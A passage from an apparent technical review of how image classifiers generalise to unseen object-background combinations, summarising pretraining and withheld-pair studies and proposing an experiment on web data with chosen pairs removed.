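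That result is weaker than it sounds. When each shape is paired with its own color, every heart might be red and every square blue, so either attribute predicts both labels. Adding more red hearts can't teach the network whether shape or color makes something a heart. More web images would normally add some new combinations, which this test deliberately prevented. The test also used only simple shapes and digits, because there were too few rendered animals for it.

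When Uselis and colleagues made the training data more varied by raising the number of values while keeping the number of images fixed, accuracy on new combinations improved. In a further analysis that included animals on backgrounds, accuracy was at chance level when training covered less than a tenth of the combinations. It reached 60% to 80% at moderate coverage and, in most of the collections, exceeded 90% when coverage was above three quarters.

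The networks with high coverage represented each combination approximately as a sum,

u(animal, background) = u(animal) + u,

where each u is a list of numbers. A network with exactly this structure could work out a new combination from familiar ones. For example,

u(polar bear, grass) = u(polar bear, snow) + u(brown bear, grass) − u(brown bear, snow).

Uselis and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can then name every combination correctly after seeing each value with two partners, provided that the lists of partners for different values are sufficiently independent. Pretrained CLIP and DINOv2 models only partly had this structure. When rendered animals appeared in new combinations, all the pretrained models named the background with over 90% accuracy, but background reliance depends on how well they name the animal, which DINOv2 did best. A classifier trained on any of these models'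 representations still improved when it saw more combinations.

### Withheld pairs and pretrained models

In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) came closest to running the test that the three explanations require. They used rendered scenes with one or two of 32 animals on one of 10 backgrounds, and withheld chosen pairs from training. An answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The table shows accuracy for small vision transformers trained from scratch.

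| Withheld pairs | Familiar pairs | New pairs, trained with labels | New pairs, trained without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 99.8–100% | below 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Animal and texture | 99.9–100% | 53.2–64.8% | 56.3% |
| Two animals | 99.9–100% | 95.9–98.0% | 99.9% |

Backgrounds were by far the hardest. Two animals never overlap in these scenes, so the network can treat them separately, but every animal touches its background. The strict scoring exaggerates the failure, because a network that got only the background wrong would still score zero.

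Pretrained image networks did much better. The self-supervised models DINO and I-JEPA, trained only on ImageNet, improved accuracy on new pairs of animal and background. DINOv2 and SigLIP2, trained on far larger collections, improved it further. Larger-scale pretraining may teach a network to separate animals from backgrounds, but the pretraining data may also have included photographs of the same kinds of animal in similar scenes, since Brady and colleagues withheld the pairs only from the rendered images. The models also differ in more than the amount of data.

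Brady and colleagues then improved accuracy without new data, by having a network draw the missing combinations. Let z₁ describe the animal, z₂ the background, and f the network that draws an image from both. In the simplest case the two contribute separately,

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂), so that ∂²f/∂z₁∂z₂ = 0.

This condition is the same for every pair, including pairs that never occurred, so researchers can build it into the drawing network in advance. A recognition network works in the opposite direction, from image to pair, and its condition depends on how real images of each pair vary. Training images can't show that variation for pairs they don't include. In the experiments, the recognition network trained on new pairs of animal and background produced by the drawing network. Accuracy on the withheld pairs rose substantially, whichever image network the researchers started with. The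 method widens the coverage of the training data, but it works only to the extent that the drawings are accurate.

### Pretraining and a bias in the fine-tuning data

Many users fine-tune a large model on a smaller collection with its own biases. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, argue that pretraining then helps with unfamiliar inputs but not with a bias in the fine-tuning data. In their example, 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. Pretraining would not help if most of the test cats were outdoors, because the problem would be the bias: outdoor cats are not unfamiliar, since the fine-tuning data includes a few. It would help if the test photographs were taken at night and all the fine-tuning photographs by day.

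Their theorem concerns logistic regression, a linear classifier with weights w. Suppose that the fine-tuning inputs vary in only some directions, and that the training loss has a minimum. Gradient descent from starting weights w₀ then ends at

ŵ = w* + P(w₀),

where the fine-tuning data alone determines w*, and P keeps only the part of w₀ in directions where those data do not vary. In the example, the animal and the setting both vary, so the fine-tuning data fixes their weights whatever the starting point. Brightness does not vary, so its weight stays as pretraining left it. The theorem takes the inputs as given, however, whereas pretraining a deep network also changes the features that describe each image. Better features for cats could help even when the test contains nothing new.

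Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the idea on altered ImageNet photographs. They fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained ViT-B/32 and compared them with the same architecture trained from scratch.

| Change between training and test | Anything new in the test? | Effective robustness from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| A colour tint goes with the class only in training | no | close to zero |
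| Some classes become more or less common | no | close to zero |
| Random tints appear only in the test | yes | substantial |
| Test photographs are upside down | yes | substantial |

They found a similar pattern in 55 pretrained models that others had fine-tuned on ImageNet. For these models, they divided the sketches and renditions into those that could pass for ImageNet photographs and those that could not. Pretraining increased effective robustness much more on the second group. On ImageNet-V2, which looks much like ImageNet, no model gained more than 1.8 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images.

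Fine-tuning CLIP on a small unbiased dataset worked better than fine-tuning it on a large biased one. On CelebA, where gender is a spurious cue for blond hair, a CLIP model fine-tuned on the whole dataset was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. The small dataset had 64 images, made up of 32 photographs of women and a copy of each with the hair colour changed. Fine-tuning on it gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though it included no men.

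None of these tests changes the background, and the cats and dogs are only an illustration. The clearest evidence on backgrounds comes from Ghosal and colleagues' study of Waterbirds, where pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k greatly raised worst-group accuracy, although the fine-tuning data was just as biased. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the rule. The models may have learned more from the few waterbirds on land in the fine-tuning data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept that pretraining can help in this way. Better recognition of birds in general could also explain part of the gain. The rule doesn't cover zero-shot models, which have no fine-tuning data, so any bias they have comes from pretraining.

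### The missing experiment

Researchers could test this directly by training models on web images after removing chosen pairs of object and background. They might pick 50 animals and 20 backgrounds, which make 1,000 pairs, and remove every image of 200 pairs. Each animal and background would still appear in other pairs. For a control collection, they would remove the same number of images of these animals and backgrounds at random. Within each collection, they would vary model size and the number of images separately. They would also spread a fixed number of images over fewer or more pairs, to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its variety. The same design could show whether curated web collections help because filtering changes which pairs they contain.

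The test images would show the same cut-out animals on matching backgrounds, on unusual backgrounds included in the training data, and on unusual backgrounds withheld from it. If larger models showed a smaller log-odds difference even on the withheld pairs, they would be relying less on the background. If accuracy on those pairs rose but the log-odds difference stayed the same, better object recognition would explain the gain. If models trained on more data did better on unusual pairs when the control collection included them, but not when they were withheld, the gain would come from the training data covering those pairs.

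Removing every pair would be the hardest part. A pair that occurs once in ten million images occurs 200 times in a collection of two billion. The filter that Mayilvahanan and colleagues used to select photographs was right about 98% of the time, so roughly a million of their 57 million images may not have been plain photographs, and sorting images by both object and background is harder than sorting them by style. Captions could also connect an animal with a background that no remaining photograph shows behind it. Researchers could avoid these problems by adding rendered animals that exist nowhere on the web, since they would then know every background each animal has appeared on. But a model might treat rendered images as a separate style, so the results might not hold for photographs.
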